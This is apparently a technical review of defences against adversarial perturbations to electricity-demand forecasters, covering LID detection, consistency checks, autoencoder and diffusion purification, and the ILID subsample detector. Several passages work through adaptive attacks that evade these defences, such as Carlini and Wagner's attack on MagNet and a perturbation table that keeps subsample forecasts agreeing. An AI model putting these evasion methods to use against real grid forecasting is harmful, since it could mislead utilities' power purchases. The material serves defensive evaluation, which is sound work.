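The detector in these tests uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how data points are spread around a given point. On a line, doubling the search distance around a point doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵈ. LID turns this around and estimates d from the distances to the k nearest neighbours, r₁ to rₖ:

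LID = −k / [ln(r₁/rₖ) + … + ln(rₖ/rₖ)]

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, the LID is 15.

Clean histories share a few regular patterns, such as the daily cycle, so they tend to lie close to a low-dimensional surface. A perturbation can push a history off that surface, so that its neighbours are all roughly equally far away, which gives a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The detector usually measures these distances between the network's internal representations of the histories and learns which LID values are typical of attacks.

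The detector did poorly against INTARG, with F1 scores between 0.018 and 0.266 across all the tests, compared with 0.244 to 0.596 against the non-selective attack. If a tenth of the inputs are adversarial, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.18.

Tokgoz and colleagues attribute the low scores to the detector flagging many clean inputs, and say it still catches a large share of the attacks. It cannot be catching a large share where it scores 0.018, because with a tenth of the inputs adversarial, a detector with that score catches at most about 10% of attacks, however many clean inputs it flags. Scores may be generally low because histories from volatile periods look unusual even when they are clean.

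This detector had no access to the order in which inputs arrived. A defender who keeps past inputs can run a much simpler check.

### Comparing overlapping histories

Consecutive histories share 95 of their 96 readings, but most attacks change a shared reading differently in each history. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* points out that these inconsistent changes are easy to detect.

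The defender stores every reading with its time stamp when it first arrives. When the next history comes in, the defender checks the 95 readings it shares with the previous history against the stored values. If the reading for Tuesday 2 pm was 1,020 MW an hour ago and is 980 MW now, something has changed it. DGA draws a new random pattern for every history, so on average half of the 95 readings would change by 40 MW from one hour to the next.

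This check needs no forecast or training data, and it works even against very small perturbations. It raises false alarms when a utility later corrects faulty readings, so the defender needs a record of genuine corrections. It must also run close to the forecaster, because an attacker who alters the data after the check can still send a different version every hour.

An attacker can't avoid the check by starting with a complete, consistent perturbation. The defender has already stored 95 of the 96 readings, so only the newest one can be false without causing a mismatch. At one false reading an hour, the attacker needs four days to alter a whole history. A utility that trusts its stored readings can also build each history from them, so that later changes to old readings have no effect.

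None of this affects an attacker who falsifies readings at the meter, because those readings are already false when they first arrive.

### One false value per hour

A temporally unified perturbation assigns a single change pₜ to each time stamp t and uses it in every history that contains that reading. Raising one reading may make some of the 96 forecasts worse and others better, so the attack adds up the effects:

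gₜ = sum over all histories containing t of the gradient of L with respect to xₜ

It then moves pₜ a small step in the direction of gₜ, with some momentum from earlier steps, and repeats this ten times for the whole series.

The paper tested the method on four neural forecasters, using histories of 96 readings and limiting each change to 10% of the reading. In a white-box attack on electricity-transformer data, the method raised the average MSE by 10.9%, compared with 4.6% for PGD and 6.4% for the best of the other methods. Those methods produce a different change for each history, so the paper made them consistent by picking one of the changes at random for each time stamp. This puts them at a disadvantage, since a change tuned for one history may not suit the next. The paper also reports that its method did more damage than the others in black-box transfer attacks, even when the others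 did not have to be consistent.

A 10.9% rise in the MSE is modest for a limit of 10%, which would be 100 MW for the utility. Even that rise required hindsight, because the sum for a given hour includes histories that end as much as 95 hours later, and the attack compares the forecasts made from them with what actually happened. An attacker at the meter has to choose the false value immediately, without any of that information.

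The forecaster that extends the last hour's change shows what consistency costs the attacker. An attacker who can rewrite each history separately can make every forecast 60 MW too high. With one false value per hour, the shift in the forecast made at hour t is

2pₜ − pₜ₋₁

Alternating between +20 and −20 MW still makes every forecast wrong by 60 MW, so the MSE under attack is unchanged, but the forecasts are too high one hour and too low the next. Over a long period, the average shift equals the average of the false changes, which cannot exceed 20 MW. An attacker who wants the utility to buy too much power every hour therefore loses two-thirds of the effect. A smoothing filter would also remove most of the alternating pattern.

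Having to stay consistent over time limits sparse attacks even more. An attacker who can rewrite each history separately can spoil every forecast by changing only the two newest readings, 2% of the history. Falsifying 2% of the readings at the meter spoils at most 4% of this model's forecasts, because each false reading affects only two of them. Spoiling every forecast would take a false value at least every other hour. If a forecaster uses the whole history, each false reading can affect up to 96 forecasts, though its effect probably shrinks as it ages.

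## Filters that reconstruct the input with a neural network

A moving average or median filter applies the same rule to every series. A neural network trained on clean demand histories can instead learn what demand normally looks like and replace each incoming history with a similar one that fits the pattern. This should remove most of a perturbation that doesn't fit.

### Rebuilding a history from three numbers

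The simplest such network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Training minimises the difference between each rebuilt history and its clean original.

Suppose the utility's clean histories all consist of a constant level plus a daily wave. Three numbers describe such a history completely: the level and the wave's height and timing. An autoencoder that has learned this returns the level and wave that best fit all 96 readings. DGA's random pattern of +20s and −20s resembles neither, so reconstruction cuts its typical size from 20 to 3.5 MW.

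With the filter, the attack on the two newest readings raises the forecast ŷ₁ = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅ by less than 0.1 MW, down from 60 MW. But an attacker who knows about the filter can change the readings to shift the fitted wave. Raising the readings by 20 MW in the right 15 hours of each day and lowering them by 20 MW in the other nine raises the forecast by 30 MW.

The filter also removes real demand that it has not learned to reconstruct. If a heatwave adds 100 MW to the last three readings, only 9 MW of that appears in the newest rebuilt reading, and the forecast comes out 91 MW lower than it would without the filter. This loss does more harm in forecasting than in classification, because each missing megawatt can lower the forecast by a megawatt. A classifier that only had to tell summer from winter would probably give the same answer with or without the filter.

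A larger autoencoder trained on several summers would keep more of the heatwave, but also more of a fake one. GenIAS, the anomaly generator that Shi and colleagues used, alters a network's compressed version of a series, so an autoencoder might well rebuild its anomalies almost unchanged.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders to detect and clean tampered inputs to image classifiers. Its detector reconstructs each image and rejects it if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. Images that pass go through another autoencoder, the "reformer", and the classifier receives only the reformer's output. Large perturbations tend to cause large reconstruction errors, which the detector catches, and the reformer can remove many small perturbations. Both parts learn from clean images alone, so the defender needs no examples of attacks.

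In the first tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, three versions of the strongest attack then known cut the classifier's accuracy to zero. MagNet raised it to between 77.5% and 93.7%, with rejected attacks counted as correct. MagNet also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 90.6% to 86.8%.

The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier but did not account for MagNet. When Meng and Chen attacked the classifier and reformer as one system, almost every attack succeeded. They then trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. An attack tuned on one autoencoder mostly failed on the other seven, so accuracy under attack was about 81%.

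### Carlini and Wagner's attack

A few months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got past the random choice by tuning their attack on many autoencoders at once. Their attacker, like the one Meng and Chen had claimed to be secure against, knew the classifier's parameters and the type of defence, but not the defence's parameters.

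The attackers trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a small perturbation that fooled the classifier whichever autoencoder processed the image first. The search also penalised perturbations that triggered their copies of the detector. They made these copies stricter than the real detector, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, to allow for differences between them. They then submitted the perturbed images to the real defence.

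Carlini and Wagner's attack produced a wrong label they had chosen at random for 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of photographs. MagNet made the attack a little harder, requiring perturbations 37% larger on digits and 50% larger on photographs than without a defence.

A standard attack on the filter and classifier together also broke APE-GAN, another reconstructing filter. Filtering increased the attacked images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8. A moving average can't amplify a perturbation like this, because its gain never exceeds 1.

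According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was less effective against attacks that keep the sum of all changes small, even when the attacker did not know it was in use. Such attacks tend to concentrate the perturbation in a few pixels, much as a sparse attack on a forecaster concentrates it in a few readings.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a defence first attack it with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence relies on secret parameters, the tester should build the attack on a copy of the defence, because an attack built on the unprotected model is weaker. In the three-number example, a test without this step would find a shift of less than 0.1 MW and miss the 30 MW shift.

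Their attack still needed the classifier's parameters, so a forecasting version would need an open model. Against a forecaster accessed through an API, such as TimeGPT, the attacker would have to use queries instead of gradients and first run each trial history through their own autoencoders. That takes more work, but keeping the filter secret would add little protection if the attacker could train those autoencoders on public demand data with the same daily cycle.

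### Adding noise and taking it out again

Most recent work on reconstruction uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a method called DiffPure. Applied to the utility's histories, it would work like this:

1. Before deployment, the utility adds random noise of varying strength to clean histories and trains a network to estimate the noise.
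2. When a new history x arrives, the filter shrinks it slightly and adds fresh noise ε: x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. The closer a is to 0, the more noise x′ contains.
3. The network estimates the noise in x′, and the filter removes part of it. The filter repeats this step on a preset schedule that ends at zero noise.
4. The forecaster receives the result.

The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the network removes both. Amerehi and Healy (2025) argue in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* that such a filter handles unforeseen attacks better than adversarial training, because its training depends on neither the classifier nor the attack.

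Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the content of the input.

A simple model of demand shows how hard this balance is for a forecaster. Suppose the height of the daily wave typically varies by 30 MW from one clean history to the next, and each reading also fluctuates by 10 MW on its own. If the utility adds noise of σ MW to every reading and the network removes it in a single step, the best possible network keeps this share of any change:

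share kept = v / (v + σ²)

Here v is the variance of that kind of change in clean data. For an hour-to-hour zigzag, v is 10² = 100. The daily wave extends over all 96 readings, which raises its v to 43,300.

| Noise added to each reading | Share of an hourly zigzag kept | Share of a change in the daily wave kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 80% | more than 99% |
| 20 MW | 20% | 99% |
| 100 MW | 1% | 81% |
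| 400 MW | less than 0.1% | 21% |

Diffusion purification with 20 MW of noise removes most of a fast perturbation but almost none of a slow one. Removing most of the slow one takes several hundred megawatts of noise, but 100 MW is enough to remove almost all of a real one-hour peak. In this model, diffusion purification therefore has the same weakness as a smoothing filter. A real network can recognise more complicated patterns, but it still has to preserve ordinary variation, which an attacker can imitate.

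### Tests on grid sensors and network traffic

In their review of defences for time-series models, Tokgoz and colleagues name one example of purification, which protects a classifier. There seem to be no published tests of diffusion purification on a forecaster's inputs. The closest evidence comes from classifiers of grid events and of network traffic.

*Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings from 41 sensors in the western United States that measure voltage, frequency and power 30 times a second. A neural network uses 12 seconds of data to classify the grid as operating normally or going through a voltage, frequency or oscillation event. The table gives the network's F1 scores with different filters applied to its input.

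| Filter | Clean data | DeepFool attack | PGD attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 51.2% | 38.1% | 8.5% |
| Low-pass filter | 96.4% | 94.1% | 60.4% | 42.4% |
| Singular value decomposition | 95.0% | 92.9% | 83.8% | 80.1% |
| Diffusion purification | 96.1% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 91.4% |

Diffusion purification did best against all three attacks, lost only 0.6 points on clean data, and ran fast enough to keep up with the sensors. Singular value decomposition is much simpler. It rebuilds the data from their strongest patterns, similar to the three-number reconstruction, and achieved most of the same improvement.

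Cheng and colleagues created all their attacks against the unprotected classifier and did not test one aimed at the filter. Instead, they give a proof that the distance between a clean recording and its attacked version shrinks at every stage. This must be true when the filter adds the same noise to both, because it also multiplies both by √a. With their settings, this reduces the distance by only about 0.3%, and the difference between two real events shrinks by the same proportion. The proof for the denoising stage assumes that the network's error hardly changes when the input is perturbed. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for perturbations that break this assumption.

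An attacker without access to the classifier might find this harder with grid data than with images. Cheng, Yu and Follum (2025), in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, tested how often an attack made on one event classifier also fooled another with a different architecture. Success rates were well below the 60% or more that they cite for images. For example, one attack made on a VGG-13 network fooled a DenseNet 34% of the time. They then combined a substitute model with queries to the target, which raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries compared with existing black-box methods. Carlini and Wagner had an easier task because they attacked the same classifier throughout and only had to transfer between similar autoencoders.

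Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, tested the method on records of network traffic, which a classifier labels as benign or malicious. An attack that changed each feature by up to 0.03 cut the classifier's accuracy from 86% to 2%. With the best amount of noise, purification restored accuracy to 78% but lowered accuracy on clean traffic to 80%. Adding more noise reduced both figures, until the classifier did no better than chance.

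They report that the best noise variance, between 0.012 and 0.036 in their tests, is close to the perturbation size of 0.03, but variance is in squared units, so the two numbers are not comparable. The typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, 0.11 to 0.19, which is about four to six times the perturbation. For a 20 MW perturbation, the same ratio would mean roughly 75 to 125 MW of noise, enough to remove nearly all hourly detail in the simple demand model. The ratio may well be different for demand data. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the noise works out at about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for the perturbation.

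Merzouk and colleagues also chose the amount of noise by measuring accuracy on the attacked data, and the best amount varied with the attack. On one dataset, it was 17 noise steps for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 2.7 times as many for the simpler FGSM. A real defender has to choose before knowing which attack will come. Neither Merzouk and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues tested an attack designed to get through the filter.

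### The record under adaptive attack

Researchers have tested diffusion purification much more rigorously on images. Early attacks on it often failed for technical reasons, and Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, list three: gradients that vanish or explode across the many denoising steps, the memory needed to compute them, and the randomness of the added noise. Their attack, designed to overcome these obstacles, broke purification defences that earlier methods could not.

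Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) propose NADD, a filter that adds much more noise than DiffPure and steers the denoised image back towards the input. The steering has to stop before denoising ends. When it continued throughout, the filter also rebuilt the perturbation, and accuracy under attack fell almost to zero.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first attack replaces the filter's gradient with a rough approximation. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks. The last column shows accuracy under PGD, with gradients computed through the filter and averaged over many draws of the noise. The last row shows, for comparison, a classifier of the same size that relies on adversarial training.

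| Defence | Clean images | Approximate gradient | AutoAttack | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 46.8% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 85.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | not reported | 63.4% | 66.0% |

DiffPure's accuracy drops from 81.5% to 46.8% as the attack gets better at handling the filter. An attacker can pick the method that works best, so the lowest score in each row matters most. By that measure, adversarial training still beats NADD on CIFAR-10, 63.4% to 59.5%. Purification has the advantage of not being tuned to one type of perturbation. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, NADD scored 44.2% under AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored 39.1%.

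All of these attacks kept the perturbation small. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes existing purification methods as ineffective against "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which do not have to stay close to the original input. This could be a serious weakness in forecasting, where a large change in demand can still look plausible.

The attacks in the table also used gradients. The random noise is the main obstacle for an attacker limited to queries. Suppose it makes the forecast for the same history vary by 10 MW between queries, and the attacker wants to measure the effect of a nudge that changes the forecast by 1 MW. Reducing the random error in the comparison to 1 MW takes 200 queries for the original history and 200 for the nudged one. A month's 10,000 TimeGPT calls would therefore cover 25 comparisons.

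The same randomness would also change the utility's own forecast every time the utility ran the filter. The utility could average several runs to get a steadier forecast, but if the attacker can query that average, the attacker also learns more from each query.

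## A detector that compares forecasts from shortened histories

The detector that Ma and colleagues presented in December 2025 makes several forecasts from different parts of the same history and flags the history if the forecasts disagree. An attacker usually tunes a perturbation to the complete history, so its effect should change when half the readings are missing, while a real daily cycle is still visible in the remaining half. Unlike reconstructing filters, which need clean training data and alter every history, the detector needs no training and leaves the histories it accepts unchanged.

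The detector, ILID (short for length independence-based detection), works only with forecasters that accept histories of different lengths, as large pre-trained ones generally do. It doesn't need the forecaster's parameters, so a utility that pays for access to TimeGPT can use it, though it requires a few extra forecasts per history.

### Odd hours and even hours

A forecaster that assumes the last change will repeat predicts ŷ₁ = 2x₉₆ − x₉₅. If demand is flat at 1,000 MW and an attacker lowers x₉₅ to 980 MW and raises x₉₆ to 1,020 MW, the forecast is 60 MW too high.

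The detector splits the 96 readings into one history of odd hours and one of even hours, and runs the forecaster on each. The odd history ends with x₉₃ and x₉₅, and the even one with x₉₄ and x₉₆:

odd: 2 × 980 − 1,000 = 960 MW

even: 2 × 1,020 − 1,000 = 1,040 MW

Without the attack, both forecasts would be 1,000 MW. The gap of 80 MW gives the attack away.

The two forecasts can differ even when the history has not been tampered with. The odd history ends at hour 95 and the even history at hour 96. Each has a reading every two hours, so their next values are for hours 97 and 98. If demand is rising by 30 MW an hour, two perfectly accurate forecasts will be 30 MW apart. The detector therefore needs a threshold that tolerates ordinary gaps, say 50 MW.

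### From forecasts to a threshold

ILID compares whole forecasts, usually by their Pearson correlation. For two forecasts a and b with means ā and b̄,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

The result is 1 if the two forecasts rise and fall in exact proportion, around 0 if their movements are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Taking every third reading gives three subsamples and three pairs to compare, and taking every fourth gives four subsamples and six pairs. The history's score is the average result over all the pairs.

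For a pure daily wave, forecasts from odd and even hours would be the same wave shifted by one hour, with a correlation of cos 15°, or 0.97. With four subsamples, the starting points differ by up to three hours and the average correlation falls to 0.89. This probably explains part of the drop in the thresholds for TimeGPT on Romanian consumption, from 0.887 with two subsamples to 0.692 with four.

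Ma and colleagues set the threshold at the second-lowest score among N clean histories, where N ranged from 66 to 134. Only one of these histories scored below the threshold, so they describe the preset FRR as 1/N, or 0.7% to 1.5%. But a new clean history has, on average, a 2/(N + 1) chance of scoring below the threshold, which is about twice as high. Over the 15 settings of the main experiments, this formula gives an average FRR of 2.2%, close to the observed average of 2.3%.

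### Results against the query attack

The main experiments used DGA, Liu and colleagues' two-query attack, on transformer temperatures from China (ETTh2), electricity demand in northern Illinois and electricity consumption in Romania. They used about half of each set of histories to set the threshold and tested the detector on the rest, once clean and once attacked. The ranges in the table cover the three subsample lengths tried with TimeGPT.

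| Forecaster | Data | Readings per history | Histories tested | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | ETTh2 | 480 | 66 | 0–4.5% | 0–3.0% |
| TimeGPT | Romania | 720 | 82 | 0% | 3.7–7.3% |
| TimeGPT | Illinois | 480 | 134 | 0.7–5.2% | 0.7–4.5% |
| Time-LLM | ETTh2 | 168 | 69 | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Time-LLM | Romania | 720 | 99 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Time-LLM | Illinois | 720 | 113 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
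| TimesFM | ETTh2 | 256 | about 103 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| TimesFM | Romania | 256 | about 103 | 0% | 0% |
| TimesFM | Illinois | 256 | about 103 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

These are good results for a detector built without examples of attacks. It also worked outside the energy sector, with an FRR and a FAR of 2.9% each on the exchange rate between the US and Australian dollars.

The test sets are small, though. When it used TimeGPT and every third reading, the detector caught all 66 attacked ETTh2 histories. A detector with a true FAR of 4.5% would still do this about one time in 20, so the true rate could plausibly be that high.

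The 66 cases also overlap. ETTh2 covers two years, or about 17,500 hours, enough for only 36 separate histories of 480 hours, but the experiment used 132. The test half therefore has only enough data for about 18 separate histories. If the 66 cases were only as informative as 18 independent ones, a FAR of 15% would be plausible.

The choice of subsamples affects error rates more than the main results show. For TimesFM, those results include only subsamples of 85 readings, about a third of the history. When the subsamples were the odd and even hours instead, the FAR rose from 1.9% to 8.7% on ETTh2 and from 1.0% to 6.8% on the Illinois data, while the FRR fell in both cases. A utility would have to choose its subsamples without seeing the attack.

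Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the Pearson correlation with a similarity score based on the distance between the forecasts. On the Illinois data, still with odd and even hours, this reduced the FAR from 6.8% to 1.0% and the FRR from 1.0% to zero. Correlation ignores differences in level, so two forecasts can correlate almost perfectly even when one is 40 MW higher throughout. Ma and colleagues describe ILID as insensitive to the choice of measure and used the correlation for most experiments, but the distance looks like the better default for a utility.

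The detector also caught nearly all white-box attacks on TimesFM, which pushed its forecasts towards zero. On the Illinois data, the FAR was 0% for FGSM and BIM and 1% for PGD. These three attacks, which didn't take the detector into account, did more damage than DGA, so a stronger attack on the forecaster isn't necessarily harder to detect.

### How large were the perturbations?

Ma and colleagues give a perturbation scale of 0.2 without a unit. If it means 20% of the mean, their attacks were ten times as large as those of Liu and colleagues. The changes would then be 200 MW instead of 20 MW, and the utility would easily spot them.

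Judging by the reported errors, 0.2 is more likely to mean a fifth of a standard deviation. R² is 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the true values, so the variance equals MSE / (1 − R²). For TimesFM, this gives 0.81 on the Illinois data and 1.05 on ETTh2. Raw demand in megawatts would have a far larger variance, so the experiments almost certainly used data scaled to a variance of about 1. If the utility's demand swings 200 MW above and below its mean every day, a fifth of a standard deviation is 28 MW, not far from the original 20.

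The successor study by Shi and colleagues, which shares five authors with the ILID paper, leaves some doubt. In it, DGA changed histories from American grid regions by an average relative squared error of 2.42. If every reading changed by the same amount, that error would equal a change of about 1.6 standard deviations per reading, or 220 MW for the utility.

Ma and colleagues tested only one perturbation size, so it is unclear how quickly detection gets worse as attacks get smaller. Larger attacks can also be a problem. Sharma and Chen's *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) studied a detector that compares an image classifier's outputs on an image and on simplified versions of it. Stronger versions of attacks the detector had previously caught got past it, and the images still looked almost unchanged. A strong perturbation to a time series could also distort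 the forecasts from both halves of a history in the same way, and so escape detection.

### The attacks that got through

Ma and colleagues compared forecasts from the adversarial histories that the detector missed with forecasts from the clean originals, and concluded that about 30% of the missed attacks had no effect.

Their table lists 21 misses. Neither error measure rose in seven of them, but at least one did in the other 14. In the worst case, on the Illinois data, the MSE went from 0.224 to 1.773, nearly eight times its clean value.

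The text counts nine misses on the Illinois data and names cases 123 and 129 as harmless, but the table lists only six misses, and case 129 is not among them. Case 143 of ETTh2 appears twice with different errors, and one row of figures appears under both datasets. The estimate of a third may still be roughly right, but 21 cases with copying errors are weak support for it.

Five of the six listed Illinois misses are numbered between 197 and 202. If the numbering is chronological, the detector failed repeatedly in one stretch of the record, and an attack during such a stretch would be much more likely to escape detection than the average FAR implies.

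### What the false alarms would cost an operator

At the 3.9% FRR for TimesFM on the Illinois data, a utility that forecasts every hour would have about 342 false alarms a year, almost one a day.

Suppose one history in 1,000 is adversarial and the FAR is 1%. Out of 100,000 histories, 100 are adversarial, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 3,896 (3.9%) of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 3,995 alarms, or 2.5%, are real.

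Catching the last adversarial history would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the FRR would have to fall to about 0.1%, and 100 clean histories are too few to locate a threshold that only one clean history in 1,000 falls below. Ma and colleagues also describe fitting a normal distribution to the clean scores and setting the threshold from that curve. In theory, this would allow a lower FRR, but the scores are correlations, which cannot exceed 1, and clean scores cluster near that limit, so a symmetrical curve is likely to misestimate the lower tail.

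The table shows the effect of moving the threshold for TimesFM on ETTh2 with odd and even hours. The last column assumes hourly forecasts.

| Preset FRR | Observed FRR | FAR | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 8.7% | 166 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 342 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 508 |

Between the first and last rows, the detector flagged four more clean histories out of about 103 and caught six more adversarial ones. That is a good trade-off when half the histories are adversarial, as in this test, but if only one in 1,000 were, the same change in rates would add roughly 670 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

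In practice, alarms would come in clusters, because consecutive hourly histories share almost all their readings. One unusual day could set off alarms for hours or days, so 342 false alarms might come from a few dozen incidents. The detector would also check a day-long attack 24 times or more. Both rates are measured on single histories, so neither shows how many separate incidents an operator would have to investigate.

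A real heatwave raises demand in odd and even hours alike, so ILID's two forecasts should still agree, whereas a residual detector would wrongly flag the heatwave because it uses a fixed benchmark. A genuine one-hour peak is in only one of the two halves, so it is more likely than a heatwave to cause a false alarm in ILID.

### A threshold that only rises

Demand patterns change, so Ma and colleagues also tried a threshold that adapts. Whenever the detector accepts a history, that history's score replaces the oldest one in the list used to set the threshold. The FAR fell from 3.0% to 1.5% on ETTh2 and from 7.3% to 6.1% on the Romanian data, one fewer miss in each case. On the Illinois data it fell from 6.8% to 3.9%, but the FRR rose from 1.0% to 2.9%.

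The way the list is updated may explain that rise. Flagged histories never join the list, so every new score is at or above the current threshold. If the threshold stays at the second-lowest score in the list, it can rise when a low score drops out, but it can never fall. This prevents an attacker from gradually lowering it with borderline histories, but it also means the detector keeps getting stricter with clean histories.

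If the threshold rose enough to reject another 2% of clean histories each time all 100 scores in the list were replaced, a utility forecasting every hour would be rejecting half of its clean histories after about seven months. The utility can avoid this by returning a flagged history's score to the list once an operator confirms that the data are genuine.

### Aiming at all the subsamples at once

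Ma and colleagues used the sparse attack on 40% of the readings as their adaptive attack. It did slightly less damage than the ordinary attack. The detector missed 1.0% of these histories, or one of about 103, compared with 1.9%, or two, for ordinary DGA in the same setting.

The sparse attack does test the assumption that perturbations cover the whole history. But nothing in it steers the forecasts from the subsamples, so it isn't adaptive in the sense that Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet was. An attacker who knows about ILID could instead search for a perturbation that spoils the full forecast while keeping the subsamples in agreement:

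maximise over permitted δ:  L(f(x + δ), f(x)) − c · D(x + δ)

Here D measures the disagreement between the forecasts from the subsamples, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. Taking every second reading is a linear operation, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can split the altered history, submit the halves to the forecaster and calculate D without seeing the detector's decisions.

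The table shows what such an attack can achieve against the forecaster that extends the last change, assuming flat demand and the usual limit of 20 MW per reading. A gap is the largest difference between the forecasts from any two subsamples.

| Changes to x₉₁ … x₉₆ (MW) | Shift in full forecast | Gap, odd and even hours | Gap, every third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, −20, +20 | 60 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |
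| 0, 0, −20, +20, −20, +20 | 60 MW | 40 MW | 100 MW |
| 0, 0, −20, +20, 0, +20 | 40 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW |
| 0, −20, 0, +20, +10, +20 | 30 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| +20 for all 96 readings | 20 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |

By changing two more readings, an attacker can bring the original attack below a 50 MW threshold on odd and even hours without reducing the damage. Even if the detector tolerated no gap, an attacker who knew the split could still shift the forecast by 40 MW.

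Ma and colleagues reply that the attacker doesn't know the split. The defender can choose the length of the subsamples, the rule for drawing them (such as taking a random 60% of the readings) and which pairs to compare. Four subsamples form six pairs, and the defender can compare any of 63 combinations of those pairs. On the Illinois data with TimesFM, four subsample lengths gave FRRs of 1.0% to 5.8% and FARs of 1.0% to 6.8%. In a test with TimeGPT that varied the number of pairs, the FAR ranged from 0% to 6.1%.

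These experiments show that the detector works at many settings against an attacker who ignores it, but not that an attacker must guess the setting to evade it. In the table, the perturbation that shifts the forecast by 30 MW leaves no gap with either split, so keeping the choice of split secret doesn't protect against it. Choosing secretly among the 63 combinations of correlations doesn't help either, because a perturbation that keeps all six correlations as high as they were in the clean history passes whichever ones the defender averages. The defender also makes the random choice only once, so the attacker faces the same detector every time.

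An attacker who doesn't know which of the two splits the detector uses must evade both, which halves the attack's effect from 60 MW to 30 MW. More splits would reduce it further, but not below the 20 MW achieved by a constant shift, which no subsampling can reveal because it raises every subsample equally. The constant shift also works on TimesFM. Because TimesFM normalises each history, the shift carries over equally to all the forecasts and changes neither their correlation nor the distance between them.

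On the scaled Illinois data, a constant shift of 0.2 would do limited damage, raising the MSE of otherwise unbiased forecasts by 0.2², or 0.04, while DGA raised MSE by 0.148. But the shift would raise every forecast, so the utility would buy too much power every hour.

Slow waves should also be hard for ILID to detect. A 20 MW wave with a 24-hour period changes by at most 5.2 MW from one hour to the next, so odd and even hours contain almost the same wave. The query attack *TSFAdv* could produce such a perturbation, but there seems to be no published test of ILID against this attack.

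### What happened to a similar detector for speech

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, built a detector for speech recognition that closely resembles ILID. It transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript. The two nearly match for an ordinary recording. The full transcript of one adversarial recording read "this is an adversarial example", but the transcript of its first half alone read "thes on adequate".

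Against attacks not designed to evade it, the detector achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 and 0.94 on two datasets, where 0.5 is chance. Yang and colleagues then tried several adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half of the recording almost never worked, and neither did attacking the two halves separately and joining them. The most effective attack optimised the full and partial transcripts together. The table gives the detector's scores against this attack, based on the share of words that differ.

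| Shares of the recording the attacker prepared for | Detector uses 1/2 | Detector uses 2/3 | Detector draws a share at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.785 |

The attack was much less effective when the attacker guessed the wrong share, which supports the argument for choosing the share at random. But preparing for three shares at once brought the detector close to chance on the two shown here, and lowered its score even when it drew a share at random from between 20% and 80%. ILID's fixed choice should be easier to prepare for.

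Yang and colleagues concluded that their detector resisted adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later re-examined it along with other defences, and *WaveGuard* (2021) reports that a re-evaluation found this kind of detector ineffective.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already evaded feature squeezing, the image detector that Sharma and Chen later bypassed with stronger attacks. The paper constructed images that the classifier mislabelled identically before and after simplification, so the detector had no difference to find. A forecasting attacker may have an easier task, because the two forecasts only need to be wrong in the same way and don't have to match a particular label or sentence.

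### The 2026 successor

Shi and colleagues cite ILID as a detector that includes no method for repairing the histories it flags. Their own system, from November 2026, keeps the split into odd and even hours but uses it differently. A trained scorer first scores the full history. If the history looks suspicious, the system smooths it and scores it again. If it still looks suspicious, the system splits the smoothed history and scores each half. When both halves look clean, the system takes this as a sign that splitting has broken up an adversarial pattern.

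The system also forecasts the later part of a history from the earlier part and compares the result with the readings it already has. An attacker therefore has to keep this forecast plausible as well, but Shi and colleagues report no attack designed to do this.

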